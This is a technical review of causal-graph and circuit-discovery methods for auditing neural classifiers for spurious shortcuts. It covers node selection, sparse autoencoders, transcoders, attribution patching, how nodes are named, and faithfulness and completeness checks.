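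The links in the graph have less evidence behind them than the nodes do. Cutting Q's two links together gives −1.8, but this total does not show that 0.6 of the effect goes through the ear node and 1.2 through the snow node. Mueller (2024) also notes in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that causal dependence in neural networks is generally not transitive: A can affect B, and B can affect C, without A affecting C. Ahmad and colleagues avoid part of this problem by measuring each node's effect on the final logit, but a chain of links from the input to "wolf" still does not show that a signal travels along the whole chain.

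A borderline result in one layer can also change the layers below it. If the snow node narrowly failed the test, Q's measured effect would fall from −1.8 to −0.6, and Q might then fail as well. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) describes this as a general weakness of methods that select a graph from scores, because small fluctuations in the scores can produce large differences in the graph's structure.

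The supplement includes graphs of LeNet for the digits 3 and 8. Comparing the node numbers in the two gives the following counts:

| LeNet layer | Nodes kept for "3" | Nodes kept for "8" | Nodes in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution layer | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Second convolution layer | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| First fully connected layer | 8 | 12 | 3 |
| Last hidden layer | 13 | 14 | 5 |

The graphs for "3" and "8" share the same three filters in the first layer and diverge later. This is plausible, because early filters in image networks tend to respond to simple strokes and edges that many classes share. An auditor therefore can't treat an early node as belonging to one class, and removing such a node to fix "3" would probably affect "8".

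Building one graph from 100 images took 23 seconds for LeNet on a single graphics card, about 35 minutes for ResNet18, a much larger image classifier, and almost three hours for the larger ResNet50V2. To save time on three of the larger networks, Ahmad and colleagues skip the 10% of weights in each layer whose size is closest to the layer's average, reasoning that these weights are likely to be similar. But filters of similar size can respond to different things, so a node may be missing from the graph only because the method skipped it.

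### From the graph back to the image

To show where the selected nodes respond, Ahmad and colleagues compute an attribution for each node i from its J necessary parents in the layer below:

s_i = (1/J) × Σ_j f(w_ji, a_j).

Here w_ji is the weight from parent j to node i. In a fully connected layer, f multiplies the weight by the parent's activation. For example, the ear node, with parents P and Q, gets (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1)/2 = 0.5. In a convolution layer, w_ji is a filter and f slides it over the parent's activation map, so the result is also a map. When the map is enlarged to the size of the image, its peaks are where the node responds most strongly.

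The formula contains no term for the node's effect on the class score. The intervention is the evidence that the node matters, and the map shows where it responds. A peak on a wolf's head could come from a node that detects ears, fur or the outline of the head against the sky.

In the white wolf example, which ResNet18 classified as "Malamute", several older methods gave noisy maps or missed the animal. The graph's peaks fall on the head and body, which suggests that the network made the error because the two animals look similar, not because of the background. But this is a single photograph, and the peaks come from only two nodes, a small part of the graph, so the background may still have contributed more weakly.

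The supplement has more such examples, which Ahmad and colleagues call "hard" because they contain distracting objects or surroundings. ResNet18 classified another white wolf as a lion, a goose as a house finch and a house finch as a carousel. In these images, the nodes from the true class's graph all responded in one region, which Ahmad and colleagues identify as belonging to the distracting class. On easy images of the same classes, they responded on different parts of the object. These pictures could help someone understand a known error, but an auditor looking for shortcuts has a harder job because most predictions that rely on a shortcut are correct.

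### Tests of the method

Ahmad and colleagues tested the method on five convolutional networks. One was LeNet, trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The other four were larger classifiers trained on the photographs of ImageNet: ResNet18, ResNet50V2, MobileNetV2 and the small version of ConvNeXt. They built the graphs from one set of images and evaluated the explanations on another.

Ahmad and colleagues first checked whether the choice of β matters by building graphs 1,000 times with values from about 0.01 to 0.5. Of the nodes that appeared at least once, 98% to 100% appeared in every run. They conclude that the signals in the graphs are "trustworthy".

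This agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds. At the last hidden layer, β cancels out of z, so the test selects the same nodes whatever β is. The same is true if the test compares nodes with one another, because a new β rescales all their effects equally. In earlier layers, weakening a signal can switch later nodes on or off, so β no longer cancels exactly and the agreement is somewhat informative. But all runs used the same network and images, so the result doesn't show how the graph would vary with other images or after retraining.

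The next experiment measured how much the attribution maps change when someone adds noise to the image. For an image x and a noisy copy x′, the measure is the distance between the two maps divided by the distance between the two images:

‖s(x) − s(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖.

Ahmad and colleagues took the highest value over ten noisy copies as the score, and a lower score means a more stable map. Their maps had the lowest scores for every network they report, by a clear margin. But stability alone is easy to achieve, since a map that was the same for every image would score zero. They also kept the graph fixed when adding noise, so the experiment tested the maps and not the selection of nodes.

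They therefore also tested whether the maps highlight regions that matter. They divided each image into patches and replaced each patch with its mean colour, in order from highest average attribution to lowest. If the map is right, the probability of the class should fall early. Suppose there are three patches, and the probability falls from 100% of its original value to 40%, 20% and then 0%. The average height of this curve is about 0.37. The score is the area above the curve, which is 0.63. A worse map, for which the probability fell to 80%, 60% and then 0%, would score 0.37.

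On this measure, the best older method, excitation backpropagation, did about as well as the causal maps on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and all the methods scored about the same on ImageNet. Ahmad and colleagues point out that only their method does best on both stability and patch removal, which is a fair argument for the maps. But excitation backpropagation identifies important regions about as well without interventions, so an auditor who only needs to know which regions matter has little reason to build a graph.

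Ahmad and colleagues tested the nodes more directly by masking them. They ranked the necessary nodes for a class by the size of their effects, masked the highest-ranked ones in each layer and measured accuracy on new images of that class. Averaged over ten ImageNet classes, accuracy fell sharply in all four networks before they had masked 20% of the necessary nodes, most clearly in ResNet18 and MobileNetV2. Half of the necessary nodes made up at most 3.8% of a network's nodes on average, which implies that all of them made up no more than about 8%.

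So the chosen nodes matter on images not used to choose them. It is less clear how specific they are to the class, because Ahmad and colleagues do not report how much accuracy fell on other classes, or any test that masked the same number of random nodes. Removing a few shared filters in an early layer might lower accuracy on every class.

In the last experiment, they tried to repair the networks by masking distracting nodes, without any retraining. They report that this improves predictions for a class and can correct wrong ones, though they do not give an average gain. Raising accuracy on one class may lower it on another. Suppose a photograph of a husky wearing a collar has a "husky" logit of 3.0 and a "wolf" logit of 2.5, and the collar node, with an activation of 2, contributes −1.0 to the "wolf" logit. Masking that node raises the "wolf" logit to 3.5, so the network misclassifies the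 husky as a wolf, an error that would not show up in accuracy on photographs of wolves.

Masking distracting nodes is also unlikely to remove a shortcut. In photographs of wolves on snow, the snow node raises the "wolf" logit, so the method classes it as necessary and the repair doesn't mask it. The node might be classed as distracting in a graph for "husky" built from photographs of huskies on snow, but only if it lowers the "husky" logit, because that graph doesn't measure changes in the "wolf" logit.

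### The claim about auditing

Ahmad and colleagues never planted a shortcut, so they have no detection rate. To measure one, they would have to train some networks with a planted shortcut and others without, build a graph for each, and count how often the graphs reveal the shortcut and how often they give a false alarm. Without those two rates, an auditor who finds nothing suspicious in a graph can't tell how reassuring that is.

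More recent work on other networks gives some reasons to expect missed shortcuts and false alarms. The first of two studies, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026), selected 12 nodes in a small language model that answers questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's margin between the right and wrong answers by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random nodes had almost no effect, so the selected nodes look important by the usual standards. But when Yavuz replaced their activations with those from other capital questions, the margin hardly moved. The activations were nearly constant, typically varying by about 0.12 around a size of about 2.5. The model needed them to be present, but they did not seem to carry information about the particular question.

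Setting β to 0 has the same effect on the receiving nodes as setting the activation to zero, so Ahmad and colleagues' method could select nodes like these. The z-test would make this more likely. A node in the last hidden layer with a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.12 would have a z of about 208 on 100 images. An auditor could waste a lot of time trying to work out what such a node responds to.

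One remedy is to replace a node's signal with its value on a comparable input instead of weakening it. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) does this for vision transformers, which are image classifiers built from attention heads instead of filters. The method pairs each photograph with a copy in which software has removed the object and filled the gap with plausible background. It then replaces the signal on one link at a time with the signal from the copy, and drops the link if the output barely changes. A constant signal is the same in both versions, so its links drop out. Testing each link separately also avoids the ambiguity in Q's two links above.

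The choice of copy affects which cues an audit can find. If a photograph shows a wolf on snow and the copy shows the same snow without the wolf, the snow signal will be much the same in both. Links that carry only that signal will drop out, even if the classifier relies heavily on snow. To find those links, the auditor would have to pair each photograph with a copy that removes the snow but keeps the wolf, as in the background edits described earlier. But the auditor would then have to suspect the snow already, and the graph's advantage was supposed to be that it finds cues nobody suspected.

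Weakening one node at a time can also miss a shortcut. Mueller warns that such interventions work poorly when several causes are each sufficient for the effect. Suppose two nodes respond to snow, and either one alone can push a later node to its maximum activation. Removing just one leaves the later node at its maximum, so both fail the test. This can't happen in the last hidden layer, where contributions to the logit add up, but it can in earlier layers. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) cites a related proof by Vaidyanathan and colleagues about interventions that replace activations. They showed that a component's measured effect includes an interaction with the state of the other components. The interaction vanishes when the network behaves locally like a weighted sum plus a constant.

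Redundancy of this kind seems to be common, at least in language models. In the second study, Yavuz used groups of 12 nodes to change three models' answers to two-step questions. In 17 of the 28 cases where a whole group changed the answer, two subsets with no nodes in common were each enough to change it. A graph that contained only one of those subsets would be accurate but incomplete, and an auditor who removed that subset might find that the model still gave the same answer.

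### Other images and retrained networks

A graph is of little use to an auditor if another set of wolf photographs would give a different one. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding, removing or swapping a few equivalent examples can change a graph unpredictably. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) reports that in language models, a new batch of data from the same source can also produce a different graph. Neither paper tests Ahmad and colleagues' method, but that method uses a hard cut-off and each layer's targets depend on the layer above, so it has no obvious protection against this problem.

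Anani and colleagues' remedy works with any method of building graphs. They delete images from the example set at random, build a graph from the rest and repeat this many times. A node goes into the final graph if it appears in more than a chosen share τ of the runs, and is ruled out if it is absent from more than that share. Otherwise, they make no decision about it. If p is the probability of deleting each image, they prove that, at a confidence level the user sets, the decision on a node holds for any change of up to r images, where r is

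log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.9, r is 5, so no combination of five additions, removals or swaps would change the decision. The drawback is that each run uses only about a tenth of the images. In experiments on two types of image classifier and a language model, the resulting graphs had up to 80% fewer parts and up to 56% higher accuracy than graphs built without this procedure.

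An auditor should keep the undecided nodes, however. In an example with African crocodiles, the procedure keeps a node for teeth but makes no decision about a node for birds, which Anani and colleagues consider spurious. Leaving out the bird node gives a cleaner graph of "crocodile", but an audit is meant to find spurious cues like this one. A cue that appears in only some of the images tends to produce an unstable node. Stability does not separate relevant features from shortcuts, though, because a shortcut present in nearly every image, such as snow behind every wolf, could produce a very stable node.

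If a developer retrains the same architecture from a new random starting point, the node numbers no longer correspond, so node 25 in one network may be unrelated to node 25 in the other. To check whether both networks rely on snow, the auditor would have to compare what their nodes respond to. Ahmad and colleagues did not test this case in their experiments, and a graph of the original network is not evidence about the retrained one.

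Later researchers seem to have cited the method more than tested it. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) group it with methods whose results "lack semantic meaning" because they are expressed in terms of neurons and similar parts. They instead start from a list of named concepts, erase these from a classifier's internal activations, and look for the smallest sets of concepts that are enough to keep a prediction or change it. Many of these sets mixed relevant concepts with spurious ones, such as water in images of ships.

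Named concepts are easier to read, but the names can be wrong. For a set of satellite images, "fairy" and "coal" were among the most common explanations for one classifier's label "annual crop". Canizales and colleagues suggest that some classifiers' explanations may look more plausible than others' because of the step that translates internal activations into named concepts, rather than because of the classifiers themselves.

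## Choosing and naming the nodes

If a graph shows that filter 25 drives the prediction "wolf", the auditor still needs to know whether filter 25 responds to fur or to snow. Some kinds of node are much easier to name than others, but they tend to require more resources or to leave out part of what the network does.

Transformers, now widely used to classify text and images, offer more kinds of node than LeNet. A transformer splits its input into tokens, either pieces of text or square patches of an image. For each token it keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Attention heads copy information from one token's stream to another's. MLP blocks, layers of ordinary neurons, process each token separately. Heads and blocks both read from the stream and add their output to it.

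| Node | What an auditor can read from it | Cost or drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron or filter | The inputs that activate it most, and its weights into later layers | Needs no extra training, but may respond to several unrelated things |
| Attention head | Which tokens it draws on | There are few to test, but each may do many jobs |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | Usually one fairly narrow property | Needs a second network for each layer, which leaves some activity unexplained |
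| Cross-layer transcoder feature | A narrow property, plus fixed connection strengths to other features | Needs a second network that imitates the first, perhaps by a different route |
| Named attribute | Its name, from the start | Someone has to label every example, and unlisted cues cannot appear |

### Heads and neurons

The small version of GPT-2 has 144 attention heads and about 37,000 MLP neurons, so an auditor can test all the heads much faster than all the neurons. A head's attention weights also partly explain what it does. If a head in a husky classifier attends mostly to background patches, the classifier may be relying on the background. But the weights don't show what information the head copies from those patches. It could be the snow's color, the horizon, or information about the animal that an earlier head copied there.

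Neurons are finer units, but many seem to be polysemantic, meaning that apparently unrelated things activate them. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* describes a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons. If so, some neurons must correspond to more than one feature, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out.

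Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents fur as the direction (1, 0), snow as (0.6, 0.8) and a dog collar as (0.6, −0.8). All three raise the first neuron's activation, so an auditor who looks only at that neuron can't tell them apart.

### Sparse autoencoders and their error

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate directions. It is a second network that learns to rewrite one layer's activity x as

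x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε.

Each v is the direction of a learned feature, each f is how active that feature is, b is a constant, and ε is the error, the activity that the features fail to reproduce. Training keeps the error small while allowing only a few features to be active at once. In the example, with b = 0, the result might be

(2.6, 0.9) = 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) + (0, 0.1).

Fur has an activation of 2, snow has 1 and the collar has 0, and the error is (0, 0.1). The auditor can now remove snow and keep fur.

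In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built graphs from such features for Pythia-70M, a small language model. They trained autoencoders on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of each layer. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as its input had dimensions. Crowdworkers rated the features as significantly more interpretable than neurons. Training the autoencoders took the most compute, and Marks and colleagues call it the main obstacle to using the method on larger models.

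Their error terms accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activity. Because variance is a squared quantity, an error with 4% of the variance is about a fifth as large as the activity's typical variation. The error can also affect the class score more than its size suggests, because the autoencoder is trained to reproduce the activity, not the class score, and later layers may give heavy weight to the part it drops.

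The autoencoder is especially likely to miss shortcuts. A photographer's signature, for example, appears in few images and covers few patches, so a feature for it would hardly reduce the total error. If the autoencoder was trained on general photographs instead of the classifier's own training data, its training images may not have included the signature at all. The classifier could still depend on the signature, but the graph would have no node for the auditor to name.

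Marks and colleagues therefore keep the errors in the graph as separate nodes. This is much better than discarding them, because the auditor can see how much of the effect remains unexplained. But an error node combines everything the features missed. If a large effect passes through the error nodes, the classifier may still rely on something irrelevant, even when every named node looks relevant.

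Discarding the errors can greatly reduce performance. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing a language model's residual stream at one layer with the best autoencoder reconstruction of the time usually cut performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. The estimate is two years old and relies on extrapolated scaling curves, but it shows why a reconstruction that captures most of the variance can still lose much of what the model learned.

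### Cross-layer transcoders

A cross-layer transcoder imitates what the MLP blocks compute. At each layer it turns the block's input into a few active features, z. It then reconstructs the block's output from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

ŷ at layer l = sum over layers k ≤ l of W(k→l) × z at layer k.

Because the matrices W stay fixed after training, Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, could draw graphs of vision transformers without tracing each image. Each feature writes to the stream in one fixed direction and reads from it in another. The connection from one feature to a later one is the overlap between the first feature's write direction and the second's read direction, summed over the layers in between.

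Two features can overlap strongly but never be active together, so Chen and colleagues multiply each connection by the share of cases in which both features are active. A connection of 4 between features that are both active 1% of the time counts as 0.04, while a connection of 0.5 between features that are both active 40% of the time counts as 0.2. Ablating the ten features with the highest corrected strengths for a class lowered the accuracy of CLIP, an image model, from 60% to 22%. Ablating the ten with the highest raw strengths lowered it only to 48%.

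Only the raw connections in these graphs are "input-invariant", though Chen and colleagues apply the term to the graphs as a whole. The corrected connections depend on which images were counted, so a shortcut that is rare in those images gets a low weight even if the classifier responds to it strongly. In their training runs, larger dictionaries with more active features reproduced more of the activity, but the features scored worse on a measure of whether each one has a single meaning. An auditor who wants clearer names may therefore have to accept more unexplained activity.

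### Starting from names

An auditor can avoid the naming problem by starting with named attributes, as Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser do in the paper that supplied the idea of "difference-makers". Their nodes are the classifier's prediction and the attributes that people have recorded for each example, such as a bird's wing pattern. The auditor runs the classifier on the examples, records its predictions, and infers from the data which attributes cause them. This does not require access to the network's internals.

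The procedure starts by joining every pair of variables. It removes the edge between two variables if they are independent, or if they become independent among examples that match on some of the other variables. It then infers directions from the remaining pattern, under the constraint that a prediction can't cause an attribute of the image. An arrow from snow to the prediction means that snow affects the prediction, perhaps through attributes that nobody listed. A double-headed arrow means that something unmeasured affects both variables.

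Suppose the auditor has recorded only the month and whether each photograph shows snow, and knows that snow can't change the month. One classifier responds only to snow. It predicts "wolf" more often in winter, but the month makes no difference among photographs with snow or among those without it. The month's influence must pass through snow, so the procedure draws an arrow from snow to the prediction.

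A second classifier responds only to the animal. In its photographs, high altitude makes both wolves and snow more likely, but nobody has recorded the altitude. Snow is still correlated with the output "wolf", but the month alone is not. Among photographs with snow, however, the month helps predict "wolf", because snow in July suggests high mountains and therefore wolves. This pattern points to an unmeasured cause of both snow and "wolf", so the procedure draws a double-headed arrow between them.

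Sani and colleagues tried the method on classifiers of birds and of chest X-rays. It suits attributes that an auditor can't easily edit, such as an enlarged heart on an X-ray. For an attribute that is easy to edit, such as snow, changing the photograph gives stronger evidence, because the inferred graph depends on statistical tests that can fail in small samples and often leave an arrow undecided. A more serious limit is that the graph includes only the attributes someone thought to record. If nobody recorded the photographer's signature, it will not appear, although the method may detect that some unmeasured factor is involved.

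### Estimating thousands of effects

A graph built from learned features may have tens of thousands of candidate nodes. Exact patching intervenes on one node at a time, so it needs a separate run for each node on each pair of inputs. Testing 30,000 nodes on 100 pairs takes three million runs.

The gradient approximation, also called attribution patching, needs only two forward passes and one backward pass per pair, or 300 passes in all. It estimates every node's effect at once as

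gradient of the output with respect to the node × (new activation − old activation).

This assumes that the output changes at a constant rate from the old activation to the new one. Suppose a snow feature has an activation of 2 on a husky photograph and 0 on a copy without the snow, and that each unit of activation adds 3 to the "wolf" logit up to an activation of 1 and nothing beyond that.

| Method | Calculation | Effect on "wolf" |
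|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 0 − 3 | −3 |
| Gradient at an activation of 2 | 0 × (0 − 2) | 0 |
| Average gradient at 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75 | 1.5 × (0 − 2) | −3 |

The simple gradient misses the snow entirely because the score has flattened out. Saliency maps have the same problem. The integrated version in the last row averages the gradient at several points along the way, and Marks and colleagues use ten. They found that the simple gradient was accurate for most nodes but underestimated effects in the earliest layers. Those layers typically handle specific words, so the simple gradient could miss a shortcut based on a single word. A sensible compromise is to use estimates to shortlist nodes and exact patching for any node that will go into the audit's findings.

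Path patching measures the effect of a single edge by changing one node and passing the change to only one of the later nodes that read from it, while the others keep their old values. In the earlier wolf classifier, cutting node Q's links lowered the logit by 1.8, and path patching can split this drop between the links. The logit falls by 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 when the change passes only to the snow node, and by 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 when it passes only to the ear node.

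Two layers with 10,000 features each have 100 million possible edges between them, so exact path patching on every edge is rarely practical. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses gradients to estimate each edge as the product of three numbers: how fast the output changes with the later node, how fast the later node changes with the earlier one, and the change in the earlier one. For the edge from Q to the snow node, this is 1.5 × 0.8 × (−1) = −1.2. The estimate is exact here only because this small network is linear. Gradients in real vision transformers are noisy, and the paper's method needed corrected gradients to produce good graphs.

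### Choosing the replacement value

Each of these methods needs a value to replace the node's activation. Suppose two nodes each have a weight of 1.5 into "wolf". One has an activation of 2.5 on every image. The other responds to snow. Its activation is 2 on one husky photograph, 0.4 on average over the dataset, and 0 on a copy of the photograph without the snow.

| Replacement | Question | Effect for constant node | Effect for snow node |
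|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | What if the node sent no signal? | −3.75 | −3.0 |
| Mean over the dataset | What if it carried no information about this image? | 0 | −2.4 |
| Value on the copy without snow | What if it responded as it does without snow? | 0 | −3.0 |

A baseline of zero makes the constant node look more important than the other, as it would with the nearly constant activations that Yavuz found. An ordinary neuron's activation may also never be zero in practice. This is less of a problem for learned features, because most are inactive on most inputs.

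The mean avoids that problem but can hide a shortcut if it comes from the wrong images. If the auditor averages over photographs of wolves that all stand on snow, the snow node's mean is about 2, the same as its value on each photograph. Replacing that value with the mean changes almost nothing, so the node looks irrelevant even if the classifier relies on it. The auditor should take the mean from a broader set of images, or use contrasting pairs if they already suspect a particular shortcut. Marks and colleagues use contrasting pairs where they have them and replace activations with zero where they have only single inputs.

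### One example or a whole class

A graph for a single image shows what drove one prediction. Chen and colleagues give one for a photograph of a school bus, in which features for colours and textures lead to wheels and windows, and then to "working vehicle" and "school bus". Such a graph helps explain a particular error, but it can't show whether the classifier makes it regularly.

The auditor usually builds a graph for a class by averaging effects over many examples, but positive and negative effects can cancel. A feature that raises the "wolf" logit by 2 on half the images and lowers it by 2 on the other half has a mean effect of zero, so it would drop out of the class graph even though it affects every prediction. A simple safeguard is to count how many single-image graphs contain each node.

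Averaging over text also requires deciding how to treat word positions. Marks and colleagues average effects position by position when sentences are built from a template, because the fifth word, for example, always plays the same role. In ordinary text a position has no fixed role, so they add up a feature's effects over all positions before averaging. Graphs of image classifiers usually merge the patches too, since a common vision transformer has 196. The merged graph is far easier to read, but it no longer distinguishes white patches behind the animal from white patches on it.

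Chen and colleagues instead build their class graphs by starting with the last-layer features that are most active on images of the class and working backwards along the strongest corrected connections. A feature can be very active without affecting the class score, so an auditor should treat these graphs as hypotheses and test the nodes by ablation.

### Giving a node a name

The usual way to name a node is to look at the examples that activate it most. *Interpreting vision transformers* also uses the patches and classes with the highest activations, because an early feature may respond to a tiny pattern that is hard to spot in a whole photograph. People named 6,600 features this way. One responds to the foreheads of various animals. Another responds to L-shaped corners that line up with the grid of patches, but not to the same corners split between patches. The name "corner detector" is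 therefore reasonable, but it would lead to some wrong predictions about when the feature activates.

A node's effect on the output can also help the auditor name it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama language model that activates on questions about a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs look unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds the word "John", since the tool is called John the Ripper. An automatic description based on the neuron's activating inputs does not mention John. In a classifier, the auditor can ablate a node and see which class scores fall. If "wolf", "ski" and "snowplough" all fall, "snow" is a better name than "wolf".

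*Interpreting vision transformers* compared neurons with autoencoder features by mixing them and asking people to rate whether each was interpretable, without telling them which was which. Sixteen people from outside the field agreed with the researchers that the features were clearer than the neurons in every layer. Both groups found the middle layers hardest to interpret, where features may represent things like vanishing points or the gap between two objects. These ratings measure whether a person can think of a name for a node, which doesn't guarantee that the name is right.

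Language models can produce names much faster. In an early attempt, GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of a GPT-2 model. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* notes that these explanations captured more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 neurons. Recent systems do much better. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents run experiments on neurons in a Qwen language model and write descriptions of them. Given a neuron's description, a second model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy.

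### How names go wrong

Comparing a node's strongest examples with random ones is a weak test of its label. The labels "wolf", "snow" and "winter wildlife" would all separate a snow node's strongest examples from random images, but an auditor needs to know which label is correct. Spurious correlations make this harder. If every wolf in the data stands on snow, the top images for a snow node all contain wolves, and more images from the same source will not help. The auditor has to measure the node's activation on snow without wolves and on wolves without snow.

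An older experiment tested whether people could use features without written names. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, replaced the final layer of an image classifier with one that used 20 to 30 features per class instead of 2,048. Annotators saw pictures of five features with their weights, but not the name of the class, and chose which of three photographs the model would score highest for that class. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 36% for the original layer and 33% by chance. Replacing the layer creates a new model, however, so an audit of it is only indirect evidence about the original.

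Wong and colleagues also had annotators judge whether a feature belonged to the object or to its surroundings. For the class "quill", the features seemed to include a feathery texture and a glass bottle in the background. This division is a useful first filter for shortcuts, but it doesn't match the division between relevant and spurious features, since a numbered ring on a bird's leg is on the object and may still be spurious.

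A correct name can also omit the direction of a node's effect. Wong and colleagues examined a toxicity classifier whose developers had trained it not to treat identity words as signs of toxicity. These words still made up 43% of the word clouds for its features, but the classifier now treated them as evidence that a comment was not toxic. Adding "christianity" to toxic comments lowered their scores enough to change the label. The three printed examples started just above the threshold and fell by 3 to 6 points, so they show the direction of the bias more clearly than its size.

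### Can an auditor read neurons directly?

Learned features became popular because neurons seemed too tangled to read. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire who had helped make the original case for superposition, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was a mistake. He reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, another language model, that treated the positive and negative halves of each neuron's activations separately. He estimates that roughly 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

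He also disputes the old evidence. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. He attributes the messy late layers of InceptionV1, the image classifier that contains the neuron, to flaws in the architecture. When he retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with ordinary improvements, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

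He thinks much of what looked like unrelated functions is "recursive generalization". One neuron began as a detector for the letters "iy", then came to respond to "diy" and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that pair of letters. Someone who saw only the final neuron might find the combination arbitrary, although each step was reasonable.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but said it did not significantly change the big picture of interpretability. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026), he objects that the claim stretches "readable" too far. Cammarata's own account gives that objection some support, since he acknowledges that the 90% depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single thing. Chris Potts of Stanford was harsher and called the essay little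 more than a hunch.

Results published in November support Cammarata's view of individual neurons. Tigges and colleagues, who include Cammarata, found that most neurons have a single or dominant role, and that silencing the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Shone and Dunlap, working at Anthropic, found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

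Understanding single neurons may not be enough to understand a prediction, though. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons per token 23 models need to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the number grew from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. Even if nine in ten of those 286,000 neurons did one job each, more than 28,000 would not. Cammarata himself says it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

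Some of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "neuron". Tigges and colleagues use it for the units inside MLP blocks. Marks and colleagues also count the individual numbers in the residual stream, so their finding that features are clearer than neurons doesn't directly contradict Cammarata. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that superposition probably occurs in the residual stream, where compression is needed more, but not in the MLP neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference.

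If Cammarata is right, an auditor can build a graph from MLP neurons without training an autoencoder, so no shortcut can be lost in the autoencoder's error. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* provides some early evidence that this could work. In it, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons help an auditor find hidden behaviours in finetuned language models. If Nanda is right, the essay changes much less. Readable neurons may speed up the naming, but the auditor still has to work out what they do together and may still need learned features for that.

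I would expect neurons to be a good place to start for a small image classifier, since they cost nothing to train.

Even so, a neuron that Cammarata counts as readable can respond weakly to features other than its main one. A neuron that responds mainly to wolves might also respond weakly to snow. Its top images would all show wolves, and its label would be correct for its strongest activations, but the response to snow could still be enough to make the classifier label a husky in snow as a wolf.

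## Checking that the graph is right

A graph whose nodes have sensible names can still leave out most of what the network does. To check for this, the auditor runs the network twice, once after ablating everything outside the graph and once after ablating only the graph's nodes. Both runs should use examples that weren't used to build the graph.

### The graph alone and the network without it

Let m be the output measure, such as the average "wolf" logit. Faithfulness is the share of m that the graph preserves on its own:

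(m(graph) − m(empty)) / (m(network) − m(empty)).

Here m(network) is the value for the intact network, m(graph) is the value after ablating everything outside the graph, and m(empty) is the value after ablating every node. Completeness puts the leftover nodes through the same formula:

(m(rest) − m(empty)) / (m(network) − m(empty)),

where m(rest) is the value after ablating the graph's nodes and leaving the others alone. A good graph scores close to 1 on faithfulness and close to 0 on completeness, because little of the behaviour should survive without it.

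In the earlier wolf classifier, the ear node added 2.0 to the logit, the snow node 1.2 and the collar node −0.2. If ablation sets nodes to zero, m(empty) is 0 and m(network) is 3.0.

| Graph | m(graph) | Faithfulness | m(rest) | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ears and snow | 3.2 | 1.07 | −0.2 | −0.07 |
| Ears only | 2.0 | 0.67 | 1.0 | 0.33 |

The first graph scores above 1 because it omits the collar node, which lowers the logit. The second graph fails, with a faithfulness of 0.67, because it omits the shortcut, which accounts for the missing third. Even a graph that scored 0.9 could still omit a cue worth 0.3 of this classifier's 3.0 logits.

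The two scores add up to 1 here because the nodes' contributions add, which they may not do in a deep network. A total well above 1 suggests that nodes outside the graph can perform the same function as nodes inside it, and a total well below 1 suggests that the two groups work only in combination.

Faithfulness compares averages, so it can hide errors that cancel. If the network gives two photographs a logit of 3 each and the graph gives them 6 and 0, the graph's faithfulness is a perfect 1. The auditor should also compare the outputs image by image, and on different kinds of image. Anani and colleagues warn that a graph built from images of crocodiles on land may do poorly on images of crocodiles in water.

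The score also depends on how the auditor ablates the rest of the network. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for building and testing these graphs, ran several checks on twelve graphs from language models. All twelve scored at least 0.91 on a test that patches in activations from another input. But the graphs for Gemma, a family of Google models, did very badly on a test that sets everything outside the graph to zero. A reader who saw only that test would have concluded that the method had failed.

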